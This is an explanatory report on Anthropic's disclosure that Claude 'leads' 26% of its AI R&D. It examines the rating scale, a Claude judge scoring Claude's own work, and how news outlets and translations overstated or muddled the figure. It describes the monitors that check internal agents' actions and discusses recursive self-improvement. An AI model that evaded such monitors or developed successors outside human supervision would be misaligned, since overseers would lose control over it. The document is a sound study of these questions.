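# Press coverage of Claude "building its own successor" after Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure

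## What Anthropic published and how it arrived at 26%

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, and Claude is the family of AI models it builds and sells. People use Claude as a chatbot and as an agent, a program that pursues a user's goal by running code and operating other software, and that can pass parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic's staff use Claude in both ways, partly to develop the next Claude. On 17 September 2026, the company reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (AI R&D). News outlets in many countries reported the figure, often describing it as an AI building its own successor.

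The 26% figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from the Anthropic Institute, the part of Anthropic that studies AI's effects on society. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the post and Jack Clark set the direction of the research, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a long summary on a Korean forum for users of the programming library PyTorch. The post came a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. Its stated purpose is to let outsiders see how fast development moves inside "frontier" labs, the companies with the most capable models. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, an article for the technology site SiliconANGLE, that the company wants to narrow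 the gap between what the labs know and what the public knows.

### The three measurements

The 26% figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, Anthropic's measure of how much of its AI R&D Claude does. Labs already use their best models to develop stronger ones. According to Wheatley, the worry behind the index is that people could fail to understand how dangerous those stronger models are.

Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents. On its most-used internal platform alone, about 30,000 agents were active at once in August, Park writes. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lü (2026) adds that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month and that the monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or some 20,000. A slower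 layer of monitoring reviews conversations afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. Classifiers and a first review narrow these to about 50 that reach a human, or one in 2,000.

The last measurement concerns compute, the processing power used in AI development. Anthropic surveyed a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and found that 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety research. For AI R&D led by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic is interested in compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs, so it could be used to help control the pace of AI development under any agreement to slow down.

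Anthropic said it would expect all these figures to shift if companies did coordinate on their pace. It also announced that it would bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. One outside study has since appeared, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

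### "The next version of themselves"

The idea of an AI that builds itself came from Anthropic, not from reporters. Anthropic opens the September post by describing AI systems as "increasingly being used to build the next version of themselves", and it used the same phrase in its announcement on X that day. Later in the post, it introduces the index as a measure of how far AI, rather than people, "is building the next version of itself".

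Three months earlier, in June 2026, Anthropic had published an essay by Favaro and Clark with a bolder title, *When AI builds itself*. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The process is recursive because the successor could then do the same. Favaro and Clark write, "We are not there yet", and add that this outcome is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Their timeline of work at Anthropic runs from people writing code on laptops, through chatbots and coding agents, to the present, when agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It gives the date "20XX?" for "Closing the loop", the stage at which agents build and train models on their own.

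Anthropic had made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people already use AI to build the next AI, and increasingly so. The second is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next AI without people, has not happened. The September sentence separates the two mainly through the word "used", which implies a user.

The figure that readers are most likely to confuse with the 26% also comes from the June essay, which reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The share of work Claude leads can be much smaller because Claude may write all the code for a task without leading it, as when an engineer tells it what to write at each step, decides between the results and joins the pieces together. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress,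 as Favaro and Clark concede. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but they call that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

The evidence on research, as distinct from engineering, is more mixed. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the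 size Anthropic sells.

Favaro and Clark make the same distinction throughout the essay. Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse than them at choosing what to aim at. They answer the obvious objection, that choosing is the part that matters, by arguing that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this, so it would still speed up progress a great deal even if it never acquired good research judgment. They sketch three possible futures: a stall, compounding gains with humans still setting the direction, and full recursive self-improvement. They think the evidence points toward the second. The R&D Automation Index is in effect an attempt to measure how far Anthropic has moved into that second future.

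### The scale

The index is based on a scale that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published on 17 June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a database that breaks about a thousand American occupations into tasks. Economists use the database to estimate how much of each job a new technology could take over. O\*NET's entry for research computer scientists was far too coarse for Epoch AI's purpose. Its first task, to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

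Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers operations, such as monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the customer-facing service stable. Epoch AI's researchers then rated each task by how much they thought current AI automated it, on a scale from 0 to 5 that Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5. The last column below gives Anthropic's results for August 2026. The range for AL3 and the figure for the bottom three levels were calculated by subtraction from the published numbers.

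| Level | Epoch AI's name | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy for a lookup or some polish; the work itself does not change | |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large portions under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces | more than 64%, at most 74% |
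| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | none |

"Leads" is thus a technical term with a narrower meaning than the ordinary verb. A person who leads a research project usually decides what the project is, but at AL4 a human has already decided that and will also approve the result. Wheatley describes a shift to a stage where "AI leads" by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction AI research should take. Epoch AI's wording for AL4 doesn't require AI to make such decisions.

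Lü retells Anthropic's example. A data pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares data for later use, fails overnight. In the morning an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, deals with any new problems, runs the pipeline again, compares the results and writes an explanation. Humans only give one short instruction at the start and do a check at the end.

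At AL3, one level down, the engineer in the same example would ask Claude what the logs contain, decide which of two suspected causes is the real one, ask for a patch, notice that it breaks something else, and ask for another. Claude might well write every line of the repair at either level, but at AL4 it directs the work instead of the engineer. At AL5, nobody would need to give Claude the report.

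The example also shows what most AI R&D work is like. Mending a pipeline is a necessary part of producing the next Claude, but it isn't design work. Favaro and Clark sort work in their June essay by how open-ended it is. Junior staff fix a button they've been told is broken, more experienced staff investigate why a network slows down under load, and the most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Mending the pipeline falls somewhere around the low or middle level. If the most senior work accounts for few tasks, an index of tasks can reach a high value while humans still do all of that work.

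The post's second figure, "over 90%", is the share of AI R&D at AL3 or above, so it includes the 26%. Most of it is work on which Claude collaborates. It would be about right to say that Claude does large portions of the work, or more, on over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D, but wrong to say that Claude does more than 90% of Anthropic's research, because at AL3, by definition, a human directs the task closely.

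### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

To build the index, Anthropic first made its own list of what its staff do. For each week of July 2026, it sampled 20% of the staff and collected the tasks they had worked on, about 15,000 in total. It sorted these into 542 categories, a much finer division than Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks, and used the categories as a fixed basket.

A Claude agent gathered evidence about the work, and a separate Claude judge then assigned a level from AL0 to AL5.

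Using Claude to rate how much work Claude does is open to the objection that the judge may be biased. Having people rate thousands of tasks by hand would be slow and, as the check against staff suggests, not obviously more consistent. Anthropic had relied on Claude judges before. In the June essay, one Claude judge decides whether coding sessions succeeded, and another compares Claude's suggestions with the steps that researchers actually took. The second exercise shows how much the results can depend on which cases are chosen. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that April, 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been a strong one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge's willingness to rule against Claude is somewhat reassuring,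 but these results don't show whether it is too generous or too strict in telling AL4 from AL3. Park says outside verification of the index would require, among other things, validation of the judge by a third party or by another company's model.

The phrase "26% of AI R&D" could mean a share of tasks or a share of task categories, the two units in Anthropic's data. Lü calls the figure a share of AI R&D "work", and Park describes the index as the portion of in-house AI R&D work that Claude leads. If each category counts equally, 26% is about 141 of the 542 categories, while if each sampled task counts equally, it is about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks. These could be quite different bodies of work, because some categories will hold hundreds of tasks and others a handful.

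The 26% figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure time or importance. Suppose a team finishes four tasks, of which Claude leads one that takes an hour and people lead three that take eight hours each. Claude has led 25% of the tasks but only 4% of the working time. If Claude led the longer tasks instead, its share of the time would be larger than its share of the tasks. A count of tasks also doesn't show how much each one contributed to the next model. A news report that credits Claude with a quarter of the *effort* behind the next Claude, or a quarter of its *design*, therefore misstates what was measured.

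### What the February figure means

The 26% attracted attention partly because the share had started so low. Lü writes that it was under 1% in February 2026. That could still mean Claude led up to five of 542 equally weighted categories, or up to 149 of 15,000 tasks, so describing its share as zero rounds the figure down. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but it affects any claim about how many times over the share has grown. Growth to 26% is a factor of a little more than 26 from just under 1%, a factor of 260 from 0.1%, and undefined from zero.

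The comparison between the two months depends on which tasks are counted. Statistical offices measure inflation by pricing the same list of goods every month, so that a change in what people buy is not mistaken for a change in prices. A fixed list of tasks offers the same protection. Without one, Anthropic's agents could raise the index just by generating thousands of small new tasks for themselves, even if no existing task had passed from people to agents.

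The basket is drawn from July's tasks, a list that did not exist in February. If the February value is comparable to the August one, it must be a retrospective score of how far Claude led, or would have led, the kinds of work that Anthropic's staff were doing in July. By then, staff had already adapted their work to Claude. Favaro and Clark report in the June essay that staff use Claude for jobs that would not otherwise have been done. In April, for example, it delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a human four years. Work of that sort gets onto a July list because Claude can lead it, so a basket drawn from February's tasks would have contained less of it and quite possibly shown a smaller rise.

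Nobody can work out the size of this effect from the headline numbers, and it would be rash to assume it explains most of the rise from under 1% to 26%. But it does mean that the rise reflects both Claude taking over old work and Anthropic taking on new work suited to Claude.

The same basket will also omit tasks that did not exist in July 2026, such as new kinds of checking. If people move on to such tasks, the index could climb toward its ceiling while the staff remain as busy as ever. Epoch AI's researchers had raised a similar concern in June, noting that automation may create new tasks and make others pointless (AI systems may have no need to write each other summary memos). They added that nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress became self-reinforcing.

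### The check against staff

Anthropic tested the Claude judge by comparing its ratings with employees' ratings. The judge and employees gave exactly the same level 59% of the time. Pairs of employees agreed exactly only 35% of the time. If a difference of one level counts as agreement, the figure rises to 97%.

The gap between 59% and 35% overstates how much better the judge does than people, because a rater that consistently gives the most common answer can match individual employees more often than they match each other. If half the staff would rate a task AL3, 30% AL4 and 20% AL2, two employees picked at random would agree 38% of the time. A judge that always answered AL3 would agree with a random employee 50% of the time.

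The 35% agreement between pairs of employees is the more informative number. Two people who picked levels at random, in proportion to the shares Anthropic published for August, would match at least 48% of the time, because so much of the distribution is at AL3. Unless the tasks in the check were unlike the rest, employees must have spread their ratings over the scale more widely than the judge did. They did not share an idea of where one level ends and the next begins, and they seem to have assigned levels roughly by intuition.

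The 97% agreement rate is weak evidence for the 26% figure because it counts ratings one level apart as agreement. It would be much stronger evidence for a claim that Claude's role in Anthropic's work lies somewhere in the upper middle of the scale. If the judge rates a task AL4 and the employee who did it would rate it AL3, the two count as agreeing, but the task is included in the 26% only under the judge's rating.

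A judge could be within one level of the correct rating almost every time and still produce almost any headline figure. If the published shares are correct, 26% of the work is at AL4, something over 64% is at AL3 and the rest is lower. A judge that rated everything AL3 would be within one level on all the AL4, AL3 and AL2 work, which is more than 90% of the total and perhaps nearly all of it. Its ratings would imply that Claude leads 0% of Anthropic's AI R&D. A judge that rated all the AL3 work as AL4 and everything else correctly would be within one level every time, and its ratings would imply that Claude leads more than 90%.

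The 59% exact agreement is evidence that the real judge was better than either of these. Errors in individual ratings can also cancel out and leave the total accurate, but only if they are about as common in one direction as the other, and even a modest imbalance matters. If Claude truly led 20% of the work and collaborated on 70%, a judge that rated one in ten of the collaborative (AL3) tasks as AL4 and made no other mistake would report that Claude led 27%. To put a margin of error on the 26%, one would need to know how many tasks the judge rated AL4 and employees rated AL3, and how many it rated AL3 and employees rated AL4. Agreement rates over the whole scale don't include those counts.

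According to Lü, Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between AI collaborating and AI leading is subjective, and that comparisons between labs would need a common method and third-party verification. Epoch AI had called its own ratings "quite subjective" when it introduced the scale. The 26% is probably best read as "a substantial minority, by one consistent judge's standard" rather than as an exact figure. The comparison with February is somewhat more reliable than the level itself, provided the same judge applied the same standard to both months, because a judge with a constant bias can still detect a large change.

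### No measured work at the top level

These doubts apply less to Anthropic's statement that no measured subset of its AI R&D is fully autonomous, meaning the share at AL5 is zero. Nothing qualified even though Epoch AI's definition of that level is fairly generous, allowing "little or no" human involvement.

AL5 is the level of the index closest to recursive self-improvement, which by Anthropic's definition requires an AI to design and develop its successor *fully autonomously*. Lü's article describes the disclosure as a key signal that recursive self-improvement is passing from concept to engineering reality. It also reports, once in its summary line and twice in the text, that no measured work has reached AL5. These statements are compatible if the first describes where AI development is heading and the second describes its current state.

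Claude is further from building its own successor than the numbers alone would suggest. Even if the 26% rose to 100%, with every task in the basket at AL4, a human at Anthropic would still start each task and approve the result. If some tasks then reached AL5, so that pipelines, for example, repaired themselves overnight without being asked, that would be a real change in how the company worked, but it would not be recursive self-improvement. An AI that built its own successor would also have to decide what the successor should be, and in June Favaro and Clark still counted choosing which problems matter among the things that people do better.

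## How American newspapers, the Associated Press and technology sites worded the story

The reporters who covered Anthropic's post on 17 September had to explain a six-level scale, and the difference between people using AI to build AI and AI building itself, in a headline and a few hundred words. They also had to work quickly, and by 10 p.m. New York time that day at least five separate English-language reports were online.

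The earliest of the five stories was Aditya Soni's for the news agency Reuters, which the Utah broadcaster KSL posted at 6:10 p.m. Eastern time as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Twenty minutes later, the technology site Engadget published Ian Carlos Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The Washington Post followed at 7:28 p.m. with Miriam Waldvogel's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building…* (2026), whose full headline ends with "its own successor". Wheatley's article for SiliconANGLE came out at 7:44 p.m. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, was last, publishing Kaitlyn Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026) at 9:51 p.m.

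| Report | Claude's role in the headline | Opening | First caveat about human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "now leads a quarter of work" on the next models | Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D inside the company | Third paragraph: not fully autonomous in any work measured |
| Campbell, Engadget | "'leads' 26 percent" of AI R&D work | Summary line: the figure came with three measurements of the pace of AI development | None in the headline or summary line |
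| Waldvogel, Washington Post | "is taking over the work of building its own successor" | More than a quarter of R&D is "now led by its chatbot Claude" | Fourth paragraph: never "fully autonomously"; supervision in the fifth |
| Wheatley, SiliconANGLE | None; the headline is about metrics | Amodei's call for a slowdown, and three metrics to support it | None in the headline or opening |
| Huamani, AP | "is helping to build the next version of itself" | Claude "is helping the company develop" its next version | Second paragraph: "under human supervision" |

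Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so the headlines are worth judging separately from the articles. Engadget's page, for instance, lists an editor, Aaron Souppouris, as the person who approved Campbell's headline.

### Helping, leading and taking over

The AP's phrase, "helping to build", is the safest of these and the least informative. It would have been just as true in May, or at almost any time in the year before. The AP's headline omits the news in September, which was that Claude had come to lead about a quarter of the tasks.

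Huamani's first sentence is a little better than the headline, because in it Claude "is helping the company develop" the next version. That is a fair description of the work as a whole, although Claude does much more than help on the tasks it leads.

The Post's phrase "taking over the work" conveys the change but implies more than Anthropic reported. Someone who takes over a job normally makes the decisions as well as doing the labour, whereas at AL4 a human still sets the task and approves the result. The phrase also implies that people used to do the work, but nobody had done some of it before, such as the 800 fixes in April. Readers could also fairly expect the takeover to be completed. The figures are consistent with that, but they cover six months and stop at 26%.

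Anthropic sells Claude as a chatbot, but most people who hear the word "chatbot" will picture a window that answers questions. Agents that run code did the pipeline repairs and test runs behind the 26%, so the AP's word, "model", is more accurate, though less vivid.

Waldvogel is more careful further down. She puts "lead" in quotation marks and explains that humans only supervise and give high-level direction, which is close to Epoch AI's definition. Her sentence still has two small faults. She writes that Claude "was able to" lead the work, as if Anthropic had tested its ability, but the index rates how much of the work Claude actually does. She also writes that it did so "about 26 percent of the time". This is correct in its ordinary sense of "in 26% of cases", but a reader could easily take it for a share of working hours, which Anthropic did not measure.

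Reuters has the best headline of the five. It includes the new verb and the rough share, and the "its" in "its next AI models" most naturally refers to Anthropic, so the headline doesn't suggest that AI is building itself. The first sentence does, because Soni describes the measures as a way to show outsiders "how quickly AI is building the next generation of the technology". That clause leaves out people, whereas Anthropic's own opening at least described AI systems as "being used" for the purpose, which implies that people are using them.

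Soni and Engadget's headline both put "leads" in quotation marks. The marks usefully show that the word is Anthropic's, since "leads" is a technical term here and misleading out of context. But they can also suggest skepticism, and they don't explain the term, which Soni never defines. Huamani leaves the marks off at first but explains in the same sentence that the word means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while under supervision. That definition helps readers who have never heard of the scale much more than quotation marks do.

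### When the reader learns that a human is there

Huamani gives the 26% figure and the caveat about supervision in the same sentence, and adds in the next that the model "is not yet working completely autonomously".

Soni's Reuters story addresses human oversight in its third paragraph, but says only that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously" in any of the work measured. This is accurate, but it would also be true of an AI that a human checked once a week. The story leaves out the part of Epoch AI's definition that says a human supervises, corrects and approves the work.

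The order of the Post's story is the most likely to mislead. The line under the headline describes the 26% as a sign of progress toward AI that builds itself "without human help". The phrase "without human input" appears in the first sentence, and "without input from humans" in the third paragraph. Waldvogel doesn't report Anthropic's statement that Claude never works fully autonomously today until the fourth paragraph, or mention the supervisors until the fifth. The three earlier phrases refer to a possible future and are correct as written. But a person who read only the headline, the line under it and the first three paragraphs would have seen three references to AI working without humans and none to the people who supervise Claude.

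Anthropic itself links the 26% to AI that builds itself, offering the index as a way to see how close the leading labs are to recursive self-improvement, as Huamani also reports. The Post's "indicates progress toward" is therefore a reasonable reading of what the company was measuring and why. But all of the progress so far has been at levels where a human takes part.

Waldvogel writes that the company did not say how close it judged recursive self-improvement to be, and Huamani writes that this was "unclear". Pointing this out was good reporting, since most readers would have wanted to know, and Anthropic's numbers could lead them to guess. Huamani could have added that in June Anthropic had written "We are not there yet". Instead she contrasts the uncertainty with the pace of Claude's growing contribution, which she calls notable. The pace is notable, but it doesn't answer the question,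 because a rise in the share of supervised tasks, however fast, doesn't show when the supervision could end.

Two of the technology sites mostly avoided the problem by writing about the measurements. Wheatley's headline and opening are about the metrics that Anthropic wants all the leading labs to report, which arguably reflects why Anthropic published the post more accurately than any headline about Claude. But readers who stop there miss the most newsworthy result. In its summary line, Engadget says the company shared the 26% "alongside three measurements", which isn't quite right, since the 26% is the result of one of the three.

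Reuters included results from all of them. Soni covers the agents and the monitor that screens them, and reports that Anthropic called its compute figures for safety research conservative because it had classified compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Huamani reports the 30,000 agents but omits Soni's detail that the figure was for one platform, and doesn't mention compute.

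### The 90% and the zero

Huamani defines "leading" in the best sentence of the AP's story. In the next sentence, the story's weakest, Huamani writes that "about 90%" of Anthropic's research and development involves "collaboration" with Claude, and explains the term in the company's words as "large chunks of work under close human direction".

The index has no such figure. Anthropic's figure was *over* 90%, and it included the 26% that Claude leads, but Huamani's explanation of it describes only AL3.

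Taken literally, the two sentences mean that Claude leads 26% of the work and collaborates on another 90%, which adds up to 116%. Most readers would work out that the 26% must be part of the 90%. That is correct, but this reading also implies that people closely direct the 26%, and the absence of close direction is what separates AL4 from AL3. The mistake therefore makes Claude look less independent than Anthropic had reported, so not every error in this coverage made the story more dramatic.

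Reuters makes a milder version of the same mistake. Soni gets "more than 90%" right, but writes that AI "also collaborated" on that share, as if it were separate from the first. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), correctly says that work at the level of "AI collaboration" and higher exceeds 90%. Haste is a weak excuse for the errors, because IT之家 published its report at 7:19 p.m. New York time on 17 September (7:19 a.m. on the 18th in China), nine minutes before the Post and two and a half hours before the AP.

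The reports also give different starting points for the rise. Huamani writes that Claude led none of the work in February. Waldvogel gives zero for the same month, citing Anthropic's post. Soni gives 1% in March. IT之家, like Lü at Yicai, gives less than 1% in February, but its loose grammar means "this proportion" could refer to the 90% mentioned just before, which would make the rise look far larger than it was. A share that stayed barely above zero until March would fit all these figures, and the differences hardly affect the size of the increase.

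The zero applies only to AL4 and AL5. Claude's share of merged code had been climbing for a year by February, so Claude was very likely already doing a great deal of the work at the lower levels. But Waldvogel opens by writing that the figure jumped "from zero in just months", and a reader who doesn't know about the scale will probably conclude that Claude contributed nothing to Anthropic's research in February.

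### One AP story, many pages

An agency such as the AP or Reuters writes a story once and sends it by electronic feed to subscribing outlets, which may edit it but usually publish it as is. ABC News (2026) ran Huamani's text under her headline, and so did WGAU (2026), a radio station in Athens, Georgia; WPLG (2026), a television station in Miami; and the Idaho State Journal (2026). The pages of the last three carry the same time stamp, 9:55:44 p.m. Eastern time. Because three editors would not have published the story in the same second, the time must have come with the feed, and software probably did the publishing.

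The story also ran in Canada, where the Winnipeg Free Press (2026) had published it by 9:52 p.m. Eastern time. In Singapore, AsiaOne (2026) published it the following afternoon, local time, adding "AI" before "model" in the headline and changing "%" to "per cent".

A search for the news the next day would have returned one reporter's story on many sites, which could look like agreement among separate newsrooms. The 90% sentence and the "none" for February appear word for word at ABC News and at WGAU, and the repetition adds no evidence for either. Web pages can carry a hidden tag that identifies the original for search engines. The Idaho State Journal's tag points to the AP's own page, while ABC News, WGAU and WPLG each put their own address there. The Idaho copy also has an expiry date of 18 October, so some of this record was meant to last no more than a month.

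The articles match, but the accompanying text, which search results and social networks usually show, differs. The AP evidently sent out a short summary with the story, in which Claude is "significantly aiding in the development of building its successor". The AP's headline had avoided the word "successor". ABC News prints the summary under the headline, and WGAU uses it as the text shown when someone shares the page on Facebook.

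The Idaho State Journal describes Claude as "handling 26%" of Anthropic's model research and development in the second sentence of its page description, but the article uses the word "leading". "Handling" overstates Claude's role in that 26%, because it implies that Claude does the work by itself and leaves out the human who sets the task and approves the result. It also understates Claude's role in the remaining 74% by suggesting that somebody else handles it, when Claude does large portions of most of that work too. The description breaks off at a comma, so any qualification that followed is missing.

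WPLG clearly improved on the summary by replacing it with Huamani's first sentence, which includes the phrase "helping the company develop". AsiaOne used the first two sentences but ran out of space after "while still being under human", just before the word "supervision". Winnipeg Free Press readers without an account saw only the first sentence and a request to sign up, so they missed both the 26% figure and the caveat.

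The largest change is at WGAU, where the page carries the AP's headline but the browser tab's title is "Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says". The tab title omits "helping" but still attributes the claim to the company. Anthropic had not said that Claude was currently building its next version, and in June it had said close to the opposite.

In Pakistan, The News International rewrote the AP's story as *Anthropic says Claude is helping build its own successor* (2026), by Aqsa Qaddus Tahir. The headline keeps the AP's "helping" and changes "the next version of itself" to "its own successor", which is still accurate. But the article's first lines are inaccurate because they refer to "the recursive self-improving abilities of artificial intelligence" as something that already exists. The AP had described recursive self-improvement as something labs might or might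 not be close to.

### Who rated the work

Neither the AP nor Reuters told readers that Claude had rated itself. Huamani attributes the numbers to the company throughout. Waldvogel refers to "an internal review of R&D tasks", which is accurate, but most people would take it to mean a review by employees.

Soni's wording is more of a problem. He writes that Claude's contribution has risen "on a scale developed by Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that tracks the technology". This is accurate, but Epoch AI had no part in the scoring, and a reader who sees "independent" in the same sentence as the result could easily think that an outside body had vouched for the 26%.

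IT之家 did include the self-rating. It explains that Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each task, and that a separate Claude model then assigned the level. It says the tasks came from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and that the 542 categories form a hierarchy, with only 378 at the finest level. To explain the scale, it compares AL0 to AL5 to the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The same comparison would have helped American readers, since many already know that a car can drive itself most of the way and still need a driver.

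The omission matters because the 26% depends so heavily on the judge. Adding the seven words "as rated by another copy of Claude" would be enough to make most readers suitably cautious, even without the agreement statistics.

No outside expert appears in either agency's story. Every quotation in Huamani's is from Anthropic. Soni reports that "researchers have warned" about agents whose behaviour diverges from what their creators intended, but doesn't name them, and the warning concerns AI agents in general rather than Anthropic's figures. This is normal for stories written within hours of a company's announcement, but it means the first wave of coverage included no independent assessment of whether 26% of tasks was a lot, or whether it made sense to count tasks.

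### "Its own successor"

The headline that Claude is building its successor has better support than its critics might allow, most of it from Anthropic. The company titled its June essay *When AI builds itself*. In September it wrote that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves", and described its first measurement as the extent to which AI is building its next version "as opposed to being built by humans". Given that contrast, only a careful reader would avoid taking 26% as the share of the next Claude that Claude built. Newspapers commonly paraphrase a company's description of itself and attribute the paraphrase to the company.

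The speed of the change also supports the headline's wording. If a new employee went from leading almost none of a department's tasks to leading a quarter of them within six months, colleagues would say the employee was "taking over". A headline has to describe the trend as well as the current situation, and "helping" would leave out the trend.

However, the 26% is a share of tasks, and a task such as the pipeline repair gives Claude no say in the design of the next model. People at Anthropic also supervised all of the work. Neither fact makes the Post's headline false, since it refers to "the work of building" and not to the design, but together they explain most of the difference between what a reader would imagine and what the index recorded.

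The noun "successor" probably deserves less blame than it gets. In everyday English, the next version of a product is its successor, and hardly anyone outside the field would hear autonomy in the word. Anthropic does tend to use it for full autonomy, as in the June definition of recursive self-improvement, and Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), quotes the company on a near future in which AI systems train "more capable successors on their own". The Post therefore took a word from the description of something that hasn't happened and applied it to something that has. The News International's "helping build its own successor" is as accurate as the AP's headline. Omitting "helping", as WGAU's browser title did, makes even "next version" misleading, because the verb tells readers how much people still do.

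The phrase appeared in the press three months before anyone outside Anthropic had seen the 26% figure. In June, when the latest public number was still Claude's share of the code, the technology site HotHardware covered Anthropic's essay under the headline *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor, Anthropic Wants To Hit Pause* (2026). The headline described a future development as already happening, though the article explained that people still had to choose the problems. The same week, Axios wrote that AI "could soon help" build its successor, although Claude had already been helping for more than a year.

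## How "leads" was translated in Latin American, Turkish and Romanian reports

"Leads" is hard to translate because Anthropic uses it as the name of a level on its scale, where Claude completes most of a task and a human supervises. A translator can translate the word literally, in which case readers will take it in its everyday sense, or describe what happens at that level. Writers in Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian tried both, sometimes on a single page. Their verbs for the same 26% range from "takes part in" to "conducts completely by itself".

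### EFE's "by itself"

EFE, Spain's national news agency, supplies newspapers across Latin America. El Universal published EFE's Washington story on Claude in Mexico City at 9:46 p.m. on 17 September, less than two hours after the AP's story appeared, under the title *Claude hace el 25% de las tareas para crear nuevos modelos* (2026). The first sentence says that Claude "ya realiza por sí solo alrededor de una cuarta parte del trabajo" ("already carries out by itself around a quarter of the work") needed to develop Anthropic's new models.

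The second paragraph uses a different verb, saying that Claude "lidera actualmente el 26%" ("currently leads 26%") of the research and development tasks. EFE corrects its own account in the third paragraph, explaining that Claude still works under human supervision and receives general instructions from researchers, so it does not develop a new generation of models fully autonomously.

Taken at face value, "por sí solo" ("by itself") in EFE's opening describes AL5, the level at which Anthropic found no work. The phrase could be defended in a looser sense, as when people say that a washing machine washes clothes by itself, although somebody loads it, chooses the programme and checks the result. When Claude repairs a data pipeline at AL4, nobody needs to step in between the request and the final check, so the phrase is true in that sense. But few readers of a story about AI building AI will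 have understood it that loosely.

The verb "realiza" ("carries out") is a much smaller problem than "por sí solo". It is arguably closer to Epoch AI's definition of AL4 than "lidera", which, like "leads", suggests setting the direction. But "realiza" could make readers think Claude carries out only 26% of the work. Without "por sí solo", EFE's first sentence would have been about as good as any of the English ones.

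For the wider figure, EFE writes that Claude "participa de alguna forma en cerca del 90%" ("takes part in some way in about 90%"). This avoids the AP's mistake of describing the whole 90% as closely directed work, because taking part in a task can include leading it. However, "in some way" is too broad, since it would also cover the levels below AL3, which Anthropic left out of the figure.

EFE makes a more serious error in defining recursive self-improvement. It describes a possible ("eventual" in Spanish) improvement in which AI systems contribute more and more to developing better versions of themselves. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since Claude's contribution has plainly grown. Anthropic's definition requires the AI to work fully autonomously. EFE's error has little to do with Spanish.

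El Universal wrote its own headline and changed EFE's "around a quarter" to 25%, although the correct figure, 26%, appears two paragraphs down. The headline also attributes the quotation "asume trabajo de investigadores" ("takes on researchers' work") to Anthropic. The words look like a shortened version of EFE's paraphrase, in which AI systems are *beginning* to take on such tasks. El Universal did state directly under the headline that Claude still works under human supervision, which the Washington Post did not mention until its fifth paragraph.

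### How far the EFE wording spread

The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color had covered the story by the next morning. Its headline, *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) ("Claude already carries out 26% of the work to create new models"), omits "by itself", but the summary includes it: Claude "ya realiza por sí solo el 26 % de las tareas" ("already carries out by itself 26% of the tasks").

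The summary merges two of EFE's sentences, taking "by itself" from one and the exact figure from the other, and drops the accurate verb, "lidera". EFE used "by itself" with "around a quarter", as a loose description of a trend. Placed next to "26%", the phrase reads as the definition of what Anthropic measured.

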